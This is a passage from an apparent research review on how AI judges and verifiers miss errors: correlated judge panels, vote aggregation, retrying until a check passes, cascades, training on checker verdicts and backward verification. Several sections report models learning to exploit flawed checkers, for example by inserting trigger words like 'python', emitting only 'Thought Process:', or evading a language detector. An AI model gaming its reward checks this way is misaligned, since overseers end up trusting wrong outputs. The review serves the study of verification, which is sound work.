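The panel beat its average member on every set and its best member on two of the three, and it cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. It also reduced single judges' tendency to overrate their own answers. These results are compatible with Kohli's. The judges were given the reference answer, so the task didn't depend on recalling facts, and many mistakes were probably lapses by one judge that the other two could outvote. GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions came partly from such lapses, and telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

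Good evidence also supports replacing a single self-checker with a model from another family, including the gains that Lu and colleagues measured. However, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found little benefit when neither judge had written the text. The study tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on fixed true and false claims. Its judges were probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

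With one kind of probe, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. To see why, write the covariance in the joint miss rate in terms of the correlation, ρ:

joint miss rate = μ₁μ₂ + ρ × √[μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂(1 − μ₂)].

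If both judges miss 20% of errors, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the new judge misses 25%, the joint miss rate is 9.5%, which eliminates most of the gain. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, the joint miss rate varied from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, so model family is a poor guide for choosing a pair.

Choosing judges by their measured errors works better. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This made the errors 25% to 56% more diverse, by a measure scaled to independent human labels, and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower out of 32. The strong judges had largely duplicated one another's verdicts. The accuracy gains are small, though, and finding such a swap requires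 labelled items.

### Counting correlated votes differently

A majority vote treats nine acceptances as nine pieces of evidence, even if five of the judges nearly always agree. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, try to correct for this. They borrow a model from physics, where it describes atoms in a magnet that tend to line up with one another. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j accepts and 0 if it rejects. For each possible true label, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

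exp(sum of hⱼJⱼ over judges + sum of WⱼₖJⱼJₖ over pairs).

Here hⱼ describes how readily judge j accepts, and Wⱼₖ describes how strongly judges j and k tend to accept together. The method estimates both from unlabelled votes, then chooses the label that makes the observed votes more probable. If W is the same for right and wrong outputs, the pair terms cancel and the result is a weighted vote, with weights that account for the correlations. If W differs, the pair terms remain, so which judges accept together also affects the choice of label.

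In an extreme case, each judge accepts half of the right outputs and half of the wrong ones, so no judge's vote is informative alone. If the judges split on right outputs but nearly all agree on wrong ones, sometimes to accept and sometimes to reject, a majority vote is uninformative too. A rule based on how much the judges agree, however, would be almost always right if the panel were large enough. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that even when every judge is better than chance, a voting rule that assumes independence can keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges are added.

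They tested the method by having ten judges decide whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is accurate.

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted majority | Ising, same W | Ising, different W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Modelling dependence accounts for nearly all of the improvement on relevance and toxicity. Most of the improvement on summaries comes from weighting the judges, which alone raises accuracy by 17.6 points.

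These gains seem to conflict with Kohli, who found that better voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent voting. That figure covers two methods that ignore dependence between judges. One weights judges by their accuracy, and the other, Dawid–Skene, estimates their error rates from the votes, assuming they err independently. Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations between judges, but not an Ising model. These weights closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

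The two papers also measure progress differently. Balasubramanian and colleagues report gains over majority voting, while Kohli reports the share of the gap to a hypothetical panel of independent judges that a method closes. If independent judges would have reached 95% on the toxicity task, the Ising gain of 9.7 points would have closed 38% of that gap. The Ising method needed 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items, and Balasubramanian and colleagues mainly compare it with other voting rules, not with the best single judge.

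No voting rule can fix every shared error, because a rule based only on the votes can't separate correct unanimous acceptances from wrong ones. If most of them are correct, the best rule accepts them all. In Kohli's MNLI test, accepting every unanimous verdict would leave 29 wrong labels out of 319.

### Letting the judges confer

Some systems have models discuss a question before they vote. Discussion can spread a correct answer, but it also removes whatever independence the judges had, because each vote then depends on what the other judges said. A unanimous vote after discussion is therefore no stronger evidence than a single vote.

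Hu studied this in *One Axis, No Brake* with small open models that answered multiple-choice questions, saw their peers' answers and could then revise their own. When asked why an ice cube melts in someone's hand, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice. After seeing three peers all choose the reverse, it switched to their answer.

Groups of models usually ended up right when most members started right, and wrong when most started wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the final consensus was right in 71% to 100% of cases when the initial majority was right, and in at most 32% when it was wrong. Increasing the group from 6 models to 24 didn't change this pattern, and groups of different models scored below their best member.

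Unanimity among peers caused much of the harm. A model abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when its peers were unanimously wrong as when their answers were mixed. The models saw only votes and, in some runs, confidence levels, so a debate in which they also exchange evidence could go better. But a system can record each judge's verdict before any discussion without extra work, and the formula for effective votes applies in the usual way only to those first verdicts.

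## Selecting and training on what the checker accepts

Many systems use the checker's verdicts to decide what the generator produces next. Some discard a rejected answer and generate another, and others train the generator to write more answers like the accepted ones. Both methods remove the errors that the checker catches and keep the ones it misses.

### Retrying until an answer passes

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly with probability r on each attempt and tries again, with the same chances, whenever the checker rejects its answer. As in the Odds Law, let t and μ be the shares of right and wrong answers that the checker accepts. With unlimited retries, the chance that the generator eventually delivers a right answer is

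rt / [rt + (1 − r)μ].

This is the precision of the accepted answers, meaning the share of them that are right, and more attempts can't raise accuracy above it. With r = 0.13, t = 1 and μ = 0.25, the limit is 37%. That is nearly triple the accuracy without retrying, and the increase is the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues measured. If 12% of the errors are in the checker's blind spot, μ can't fall below 0.12 even when the checker reads each answer many times, so the limit can't exceed 55%.

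Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out this limit and measured it on two sets of short programming problems. Each problem's original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests showed which programs were correct. One problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program converted every number to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

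Retrying also makes the delivered answers less accurate on average. In Stroebl and colleagues' simple model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy (r = 0.87) and 42% are hard (r = 0.13). The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. For 1,000 problems, this gives the following results.

| Attempts allowed | Right programs delivered | Wrong programs delivered | Nothing accepted yet | Right among delivered |
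|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 110 | 331 | 83.5% |
| 2 | 644 | 172 | 184 | 79.0% |
| 3 | 672 | 211 | 117 | 76.1% |
| 4 | 688 | 236 | 76 | 74.4% |
| No limit | 716 | 284 | 0 | 71.6% |

The miss rate is 25% on every attempt, but the mix of problems changes. Most easy problems are finished after the first attempt, leaving mostly hard ones, on which the generator writes many more wrong programs than right ones. The third attempt adds 28 right programs and 39 wrong ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even ignoring the expense of making attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. When they set the harm lower, the best number varied a lot between models, for reasons they could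 not identify.

A system can also generate a fixed number of answers and keep the one its judge rates highest. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judge them itself. Picking the top-rated program instead of a random one raised the judge's approval rate from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger judge from the same family did better, but its approval rate for the programs it picked was still 38 points above their true pass rate.

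Part of such a gap can be luck, since the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops (2026)* measures this in systems that repeatedly edit their own programs and keep the best-scoring version. With 16 reused test items, the final program scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on new items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. More items reduce the effect of luck, but they don't reveal an error that the scoring method misses on every item.

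### A cheap model with a stronger checker

Companies often save money with a cascade, in which a cheap model answers every query, a stronger model checks the answers, and an expensive model replaces the rejected ones. In August 2026, Rajput and colleagues studied what such a checker misses and whether training the cheap model on the replacements would make the system cheaper over time.

Measuring how many errors the checker misses requires the correct answers, which aren't available when a cascade is in use, so Rajput and colleagues used maths problems with known answers. The checker received the problem and the full solution but not the reference answer. A separate program compared each final answer with the reference, and the team used the result only for measurement, not to route queries or choose training data.

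When GPT-4o mini checked school maths, its miss rate rose from 0.12 for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 for one with 14 billion. Between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the differences were within the margin of error, so the rise seems to level off. The increase is consistent with the earlier finding by Zhou, Xu and colleagues that stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch.

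The rise may be exaggerated, though. The 32-billion-parameter model was marked wrong on 67 of 300 problems, which is a lot for school maths. In Zhou's experiments, a newer model with only 4 billion parameters solved 93% of problems from the same collection. The matching program may have marked some correct solutions wrong, perhaps because of their format, in which case the checker was right to accept them. Such cases would make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors than of a weak model's.

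A higher miss rate can outweigh the benefit of a better generator. Suppose a weak generator gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and a strong one gets 20 wrong, and the checker misses 12% of the weak generator's errors and 55% of the strong one's. It then accepts about 7 wrong answers from the weak generator and 11 from the strong one. If the expensive model always corrects what the checker rejects, the cascade with the stronger generator is cheaper but delivers more errors. Stroebl and colleagues looked only at accepted answers, so their findings are consistent with this. Assuming the checker accepts all right answers, 15% of the weak generator's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 12% of the strong one's.

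A better checker misses far fewer errors. On hard competition problems with a 7-billion-parameter generator, GPT-4o mini missed 42% of errors and GPT-4.1 missed about 5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 46% of all answers, which would send nearly half of the queries to the expensive model. Rajput and colleagues conclude that using a better checker to reduce missed errors cancels the savings from avoiding that model.

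Their figures suggest that most of the expense comes from using a cheap model on problems it often gets wrong, and only some of it from the checker's mistakes. Of 200 answers, about 78 were wrong. GPT-4.1 caught roughly 74 of these and also rejected about 18 of the 122 right answers. A perfect checker would still have rejected 39% of all answers.

The team also calculated the error rate an operator would see by relying on the checker. It stayed near 3% while they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on school maths, but the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%.

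The cascade's design nearly guarantees the low figure. The delivered answers combine the expensive model's replacements with cheap-model answers that the checker has already accepted. Because the checker's verdicts were fixed, it would accept those cheap-model answers again on a second look, so only the replacements could count as errors. The true error rate was near 13% even in a cascade without training. Rajput and colleagues ran the training with only one random seed, so another run might go differently, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

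### The proposed error floor

Rajput and colleagues had hoped that the cheap model would improve as it trained on corrected answers. They also argue that there would be a limit to this improvement, because errors that the checker misses never enter the training data. Let q₀ be the generator's initial error rate and μ₀ the checker's initial miss rate. They conjecture that the delivered error rate would level off at or somewhat below

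q₀ × μ₀.

For example, if the generator is wrong on 40 of 100 questions and the checker misses 30% of the errors, it catches 28 and misses 12. Training might eventually eliminate the 28, but nothing in the data would directly correct the other 12. This assumes that the blind spot stays the same and that users keep asking similar questions. Learning from the 28 corrections might also fix some of the 12, so fewer errors would remain. If the system also trained on accepted answers, the generator would be taught that the missed errors were correct, so more would remain.

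The evidence for the floor comes from a simulation in which a simple program sorts inputs into ten classes and a checker approves everything in one fixed region. The initial error rate was 43.8% and the checker missed 76.4% of errors, so the formula gives a delivered error rate of 33%. The delivered error rate fell from 33% to 25% and stayed there. When accepted answers were added to the training data, it ended at 30%. The checker's estimate of the error rate was below 5% throughout.

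This is weak support because, as Rajput and colleagues acknowledge, some floor is almost inevitable when a checker never sends part of the inputs for correction. A control run also casts doubt on the proposed cause. They trained the same program with a perfect checker, again using only rejected answers, and it was still wrong on 28.3% of inputs, compared with 30.4% under the faulty checker. The missing corrections therefore account for only about two percentage points. Most of the remaining errors were ones the program failed to unlearn even with corrections, and they reached users because the checker didn't stop them.

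Using four checkers with independent blind spots cut the simulated floor from 25% to 14%. Kohli found that real judges share many of their errors, so a real panel would probably gain less. Having a perfect checker audit a random 40% of items lowered the floor only to 22%, because the ordinary checker could already judge many of the audited items.

Rajput and colleagues trained two language models on corrections, and both got worse whether the corrections came from GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o or a larger model of the same family. With repeated training, the error rate climbed to 100% as the models lost the required answer format. Neither model reached the stage where the floor could matter, so the floor is still a conjecture for language models.

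### Errors shared within a training group

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a training method that scores a group of answers to one prompt. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. Training then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Random checking errors mostly weaken the training signal. A right answer earns an average reward of t and a wrong one earns μ, so the average advantage of being right is t − μ. With t = 0.9 and μ = 0.3, that advantage is 0.6, compared with 1 with a perfect checker. *Rate or Fate? (2026)* shows that this difference determines the direction and strength of the training signal. As long as it is positive, the theory predicts that learning will be slower but still go in the right direction.

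That prediction depends on the errors averaging out. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, five because of mistake A and three because of mistake B. If the checker misses errors at random, it rewards both mistakes equally often, and over many groups training favors neither. If it always misses A and always catches B, answers with A earn 1 and answers with B earn 0. The average is 5/8, so training makes A more common and B less common every time this happens. Once all eight answers contain A, they all earn 1 and the generator learns nothing from the group. It also learns nothing if the checker gives eight right answers 0 because they say "1/2" and the answer key says "0.5".

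*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* obtained its correlation of 0.53 from 24,998 groups of eight maths answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was 0.69 for square roots and 0.47 for fractions, but near zero for answers with a unit attached. One would expect this if some checkers can't read certain notation.

However, eight attempts at a hard problem also tend to be wrong together. The study used the checkers' verdicts and the answer keys, not its 5,556 human labels, and it did not separate shared difficulty from shared notation. It also compared four rule-based checkers, and any two of them disagreed in at most 0.83% of groups about whether some answer was above or below its group's average. The study didn't train a model, so it can't show how much these errors affect learning.

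Errors shared by a whole group can do less harm than independent ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment that deliberately reversed rewards. Reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that in many groups the answers are all right or all wrong. If all eight answers in a group are right and the checker rejects all of them, the rewards are equal and the generator doesn't change. If the checker rejects only one, training pushes the generator away from a correct answer.

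Training on real faulty tests can also do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained small models on 250 short programming tasks. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used about a hundred additional tests per task instead. In the runs with the original tests, 12% to 14% of the groups of programs with at least one pass had no program that also passed the additional tests. All the positive reward in those groups went to programs that were probably wrong, although the additional tests had faults too. For the main model, an audit confirmed that 48% of the programs that passed only the original tests were wrong.

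Even so, after 400 training steps, the main model did only 0.2 points worse on new tasks than the same model trained with the additional tests, and the difference was unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. The model trained without the additional tests had a training score 8.4 points higher because the original tests were more lenient. Zhang found that the models already made the same mistakes before training and did not make them more often as training went on. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the results could differ for larger models trained for longer.

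### When training makes misses more common

Each of Zhang's faulty tests accepted particular wrong programs for one task, so a model could not use what it learned from one test to pass the others. A flaw is more dangerous if the same trick works on every task. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such flaws in a checker for sums of decimal numbers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer containing "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a faultless checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

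The words "certainly" and "python" led to such different results because they appeared in different kinds of answers. "Certainly" usually opened an ordinary calculation, so the model could add it and still work out the sum. Answers with "python" tended to contain a snippet of code followed by an invented result, so the checker's reward for that word trained the model to stop calculating.

The miss rate at the start of training poorly predicted how much the checker would harm learning. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, and learning levelled off too early. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range, so that wrong answers could pass only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This checker missed fewer errors at first but led to worse results, presumably because it kept pushing the model in one direction.

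Wrongly rejecting right answers did less harm, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Unplanned flaws can cause collapse too. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept text that opened like reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the generator can learn to trigger the error. That seems right for these cases, but of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

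Someone reading the outputs would quickly notice a model that answers every question with "Thought Process:". Zhou's training experiments produced errors that are harder to spot. Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems, judged its own answers and learned to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou restricted its reasoning, so it got only about 20% of the problems right. After two rounds of training, it still got about 20% right, but the share of answers it accepted had risen from 72% to 94%. The acceptance rate did not inflate in this way when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones.

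Judges that had no part in the training also missed the new errors more often. Llama's miss rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. In a separate experiment, Zhou rewarded only answers that judges from three model families all accepted. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the miss rate of a fourth judge, not used in the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

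These figures come from a model that was wrong most of the time. The acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so the largest possible gap shrinks as the generator improves. When Qwen3-4B could reason freely and started at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only 9 points. The effect also varied between runs, appearing in three of five when Gemma was both generator and judge.

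Egashira and colleagues found that replacing the flawed checker with a faultless one at regular intervals can limit the damage. Using the faultless checker on every tenth step prevented most of the loss where learning had levelled off too early, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model still produced the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning.

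## Checking an answer by working back from it

Few systems have a faultless checker. A more practical option is to ask an ordinary checker a separate question, so that it misses different errors. Backward verification hides one fact in the problem from the checker, which then has to work out that fact by assuming the answer is right. If its result differs from the original fact, the answer is suspect.

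Suppose a shop sells 12 boxes of 8 pens and customers return 20 pens. How many stay sold? The right answer is 12 × 8 − 20 = 76. A checker can work back from 76 by treating the number of returns as unknown and calculating it from the other numbers. This gives 96 − 76 = 20, which matches the problem.

If the solver slips in the subtraction and gets 86, working back gives 96 − 86 = 10 returns, so the check catches the error. Someone who repeated the subtraction might make the same slip. Working back uses a different calculation, and a second slip would hide the first only if it were exactly the right size.

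The choice of number to hide matters too. The solver could also have reached 86 by miscalculating 12 × 8 as 106. A checker looking for the number of returns has to do the same multiplication, and if it also gets 106, it recovers 20 and accepts the answer. If it looks for the number of pens per box instead, it calculates (86 + 20)/12 and gets about 8.8, not 8.

Another solver misreads the problem and adds the returns, getting 116. A checker that misreads it the same way subtracts 96 from 116, recovers the 20, and accepts the wrong answer. Hiding the 8 or the 12 instead doesn't help, because (116 − 20)/12 is 8 and (116 − 20)/8 is 12.

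Let f be the rule that turns the hidden number h into the right answer, f(h). If different values of h always give different answers, reversing f leads back to h only from the right answer. A solver who misreads the problem uses some other rule, g, and a checker that reverses g will recover h from the wrong answer, g(h), so the wrong answer passes the check. Working backwards therefore makes the solver and checker less likely to make the same calculation slip, but it doesn't expose a misreading they share.

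A checker that read the pen problem correctly would get 96 − 116 = −20 returns and reject the answer. But the wrong answer may encourage the misreading, since only the misreading gives a sensible number of pens. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from its collection of reversed maths problems. A model correctly worked out −1, rejected that result because a number of feet can't be negative, and changed its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem.

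### Choosing between candidate answers

*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses backward questions to choose among several answers from one model. The model solves the problem five times. For each different answer, it restates the question and answer as a fact, such as "76 pens stayed sold". The method then hides each number in the problem in turn and asks the model ten times to recover it. An answer scores a point each time the model recovers a number, and the method picks the answer with the highest score.

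On school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model from 60.8% to 65.1%. But when Weng and colleagues used the scores to choose between the two most popular answers from a majority vote, accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%. Slips tend to differ from one attempt to the next, so voting had probably already removed many of the errors that working backwards is good at catching.

The scores also often failed to identify the right answer. When the candidates included the right answer and at least one wrong one, the method chose the right one 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random choice.

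Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, simplified the question and combined the two kinds of vote. Their method leaves the problem's wording alone, replaces one number with x, and adds a sentence that gives the candidate answer and asks for x. An answer's forward share is the fraction of solutions that reached it. Its backward share is the fraction of all successful recoveries, across the candidates, that came from assuming that answer. The method picks the answer with the highest value of

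√(forward share × backward share).

In one example, three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69, and the question asks for the smallest. The right answer is 21, but 24 of 40 solutions gave 23 and 16 gave 21. The model was then given each answer and had to recover the 69, which was hidden. It got 69 in all ten tries from 21 but got 75 every time from 23. The score for 21 is √(0.4 × 1), or about 0.63, and the score for 23 is almost zero, so the backward votes overturned the majority.

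Such reversals were uncommon. Compared with majority voting, the combined method raised average accuracy over six sets of maths problems from 86.0% to 87.0% with GPT-3.5 and from 91.6% to 91.9% with GPT-4. Of the 505 problems that GPT-3.5's majority vote got wrong, 211 had no right answer among the samples. The combined method reduced the other 294 failures to 240.

Jiang and colleagues also found that models recovered the hidden number about twice as often from a right answer as from a wrong one, so Λ in the Odds Law is only about 2 for a single backward question. Even 2 may be too high, because wrong answers come more often from hard problems, where the backward question is probably harder too.

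*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains with newer models. Choosing answers by their backward scores raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on two sets of competition problems from 68.4% to 77.7%. However, the baseline is the model's ordinary accuracy. A majority vote would have been harder to beat, and the results of Weng and colleagues suggest that much of the gain might disappear against one.

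The same team used backward questions as a training reward. A small model trained this way improved about as fast as one rewarded for matching the true answers, and both reached about 35% accuracy after 600 steps. In that run, at least, the errors that the backward question missed did not noticeably hinder learning.

### When the backward question is too hard

A backward check will reject a right answer if the model can't solve the reversed problem, and early models often couldn't. Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023), in *Fill in the Blank*, found that GPT-4 solved 92.8% of a set of school maths problems, but when given the right answer and asked for a number missing from the problem, it succeeded only 38.6% of the time. The wording was part of the difficulty, since GPT-3.5's success rate in the same study rose from 10.8% to 36.1% when it first rewrote each backward problem as an ordinary question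 about x.

Three years later, Zhao and colleagues found much smaller gaps. Most of the larger open models they tested solved reversed school problems about as often as the originals, to within five percentage points. Results on harder problems were mixed. On one year's problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters solved 56.8% of the originals but only 37.5% of the reversed versions. On the next year's problems, Gemma 3 27B improved from 16.4% to 43.6%, so a problem can also be easier in reverse. Each of these sets has fewer than 30 reversed problems. Zhao and colleagues also kept only problems that Gemini 3 Flash could solve in reverse, which probably makes backward reasoning look easier than it is.

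Related models tended to fail on the same reversed problems. For pairs of models, Zhao and colleagues took the competition-style problems that either model had solved forwards but not backwards, and measured what share both had in common. The average overlap was 38% for two models from the same family and 18% for models from different families. A second checker from the same family as the first is therefore likely to repeat many of its false rejections when given the backward question.

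### BiVerify

Checking a solution both forward and backward may catch more errors than either check alone. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on finished solutions to competition problems. Its backward check tests the final answer against the problem's conditions, for instance by substituting it into an equation. This is broader than recovering a hidden number, but it also bypasses the reasoning that led to the answer.

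The forward check splits the solution into its key claims and tests whether each follows from the problem and the claims before it. It also tests whether the solution is complete. If the problem is to find every x with x² = 4, the answer x = 2 passes a check by substitution, but the forward check should show that −2 is missing.

Both checks can use the same tools, including SymPy, which does algebra, and Z3, which determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. The tools do the calculations, and a language model writes the conditions to test and gives the verdict. In the pen problem, the tools would show that 86 is wrong. But if the model wrote its condition from the misread problem, they would correctly confirm that 116 − 20 = 12 × 8.

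The system runs the backward check first and, if the solution passes, the forward check. After a failure, it either revises the solution or repairs the check, then runs the check again in the same direction. Revising the solution cancels both earlier verdicts, so the system accepts a solution only when the same version has passed both checks. Otherwise, it might accept a new version that had passed only one check because an old version had passed the other. If no version has passed both after four checks, the system returns the latest one.

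Zou and colleagues ran the system on 170 problems with seven configurations of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models, which gave 1,190 initial solutions. Of these, 543 were right and 647 were wrong.

| Method | Right at the end | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.6% | – | – |
| Backward only | 54.4% | 119 | 15 |
| Forward only | 61.4% | 210 | 22 |
| Both | 65.7% | 261 | 22 |

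The best competing method, in which a model revises its work using its own feedback, reached 52.2%. That method had no mathematical tools, so the 13.5-point difference is weak evidence for the value of checking in two directions. The 4.3-point gain over the forward check alone is better evidence, because both versions had the tools.

That gain varied a lot between models. Adding the backward check raised DeepSeek-V4 Flash from 60.6% to 71.2%, but GPT-5.4 mini scored 70.6% with or without it. The backward-only results are also puzzling. Backward steps in the full system corrected 199 more answers than they spoiled, while the backward-only version corrected only 104 more than it spoiled, even though both began with a backward check of the same solutions.

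The system stops after one check in each direction only when both checks accept the solution. It did so on 421 solutions, of which about 81% were right and roughly 80 were wrong. The two checks therefore accepted about 63% of the right initial answers and about 12% of the wrong ones on the first try, so acceptance by both multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about five. Zou and colleagues don't classify the 80 errors, so some may be shared misreadings and others may involve conditions that neither check tested.

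BiVerify takes a lot of computation. With DeepSeek-V4 Flash's reasoning mode turned off, checking and correcting one solution took an average of 28 model calls, 534,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and 7.2 minutes, and the checks raised accuracy from 44.1% to 71.2%. A rival method that checks answers by running programs took twice as many tokens and 20 minutes. With the reasoning mode on, the model solved 88.8% of the problems unaided, and BiVerify left that figure unchanged. Turning on the reasoning mode therefore improved accuracy more than BiVerify did, and almost certainly took less computation.

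### Problems with no way back

An answer seldom contains enough information to reconstruct the whole problem. If a box holds 3 red balls and 5 blue ones, the total is 8, but as She and colleagues point out, 8 is also the answer to many other questions. Backward checks therefore hide only one fact from the problem and leave the rest visible.

Even when only one fact is hidden, more than one value may fit the answer. A shop that packs 100 pens into boxes of 8 needs 13 boxes, but any number of pens from 97 to 104 would also need 13. A checker that works back from 13 boxes to 104 pens would wrongly reject the answer because 104 doesn't match the original 100. It could avoid this by checking whether 100 pens need 13 boxes, but that means solving the original problem again.

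Some numbers in a problem have no bearing on the answer. In an example from Weng and colleagues, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, and the unknown is Dana's weekend pay. Friday's hours can't be recovered from that pay because they don't affect it. When a method compares several candidate answers, such a number does little harm because it is equally hard to recover from all of them. But a checker that had to accept or reject a single answer by trying to recover that number would reject the right answer.

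The opposite fault, in which the hidden number can be recovered even from a wrong answer, lets errors through. Zhao and colleagues tried to reverse a problem about how many ways 7 people can sit at a round table if no two of "the 3 people Pierre, Rosa, and Thomas" are neighbours. If the 3 is hidden, a checker could still find it by counting the names.

Zhao and colleagues found a usable reversal for 93% to 100% of the problems in each of six collections by trying different numbers. They could test each reversal with the known right answer, but a checker in ordinary use has only the candidate, so a failed recovery could mean that either the answer or the backward question is wrong. Careful selection of hidden facts still helps. When She and colleagues stopped filtering them for a unique and recoverable value, the average accuracy of their two trained models fell by 3.6 and 5.4 points.

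Answers that contain little information are harder to check this way. If the pen problem asked only whether more than 50 pens stayed sold, the answer "yes" would fit any number of returns from 0 to 45. For such questions, Weng and colleagues add the answer to the facts of the problem and ask whether everything is correct. This is close to asking again whether the answer is right, and the gains were smaller. The stronger of their two models gained an average of 0.8 points on two non-mathematical tasks, compared with 2.8 points on arithmetic.

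A translation can be checked by translating it back. But She and colleagues note that a correct German version of "the quick brown fox" can return as "the fast brown fox", and a strict comparison would penalise it for the synonym. A summary is meant to leave things out, so a missing detail may not be an error. For an essay or a piece of advice, there may be no fact that a checker could hide and then try to recover to test whether the text is good.

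## Asking a narrower question while the answer is hidden

Working backwards only works when a checker can use the answer to recover some fact in the problem, which is seldom possible with a list of names or a reading of an X-ray. The checker can instead keep the problem visible, hide the answer, and ask about something the answer depends on. If a list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton, the checker can ask where she was born without mentioning the list.

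### Why a checker agrees with what it is shown

One reason to hide the answer is that language models tend to approve finished work. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They collected about 1,300 runs by agents that operate websites and desktop programs, and had 14 models or model settings judge the runs from screenshots and actions. GPT-4.1 mini accepted 96% of the successful runs, but also 60% of the failed ones. GPT-5 did best, accepting 86% of the successful runs and 22% of the failed ones. Both are old models, and newer judges probably do better.

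In one task, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product and put the first result in the cart, without sorting by price or checking out, and the judge approved. Voting hardly helped with such cases. On one of the two test sets, the judge caught 47% of failed runs with a single verdict and 48% with a majority vote. When Andrade and colleagues drew many verdicts on each failed run, only 48% of them were right, so the correct verdict had no majority.

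A test in the VeriMap study of medical images shows how far a proposed answer can sway a checker. Jin and colleagues took 255 questions on which Phi-4 had accepted one answer, then proposed a different answer to each. Phi-4 accepted both answers in 187 cases (73%). When one answer was a plain yes and the other a plain no, it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

A general habit of saying yes doesn't seem to explain this bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models given survey-style questions in three languages leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. A finished answer may have more influence because it gives the model a line of reasoning to follow. Andrade and colleagues saw judges write arguments in favour of runs that had plainly failed. They suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible, but they didn't test this.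 The bias also appeared when the judge and the agent came from different model families, so a model's tendency to accept its own errors can't fully explain it.

A hint about the verdict may also affect judges that can run their own tests. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests that the hint can influence which tests such a judge runs and how it interprets the results, though less so when one narrow test is enough to decide the verdict.

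### Chain-of-Verification

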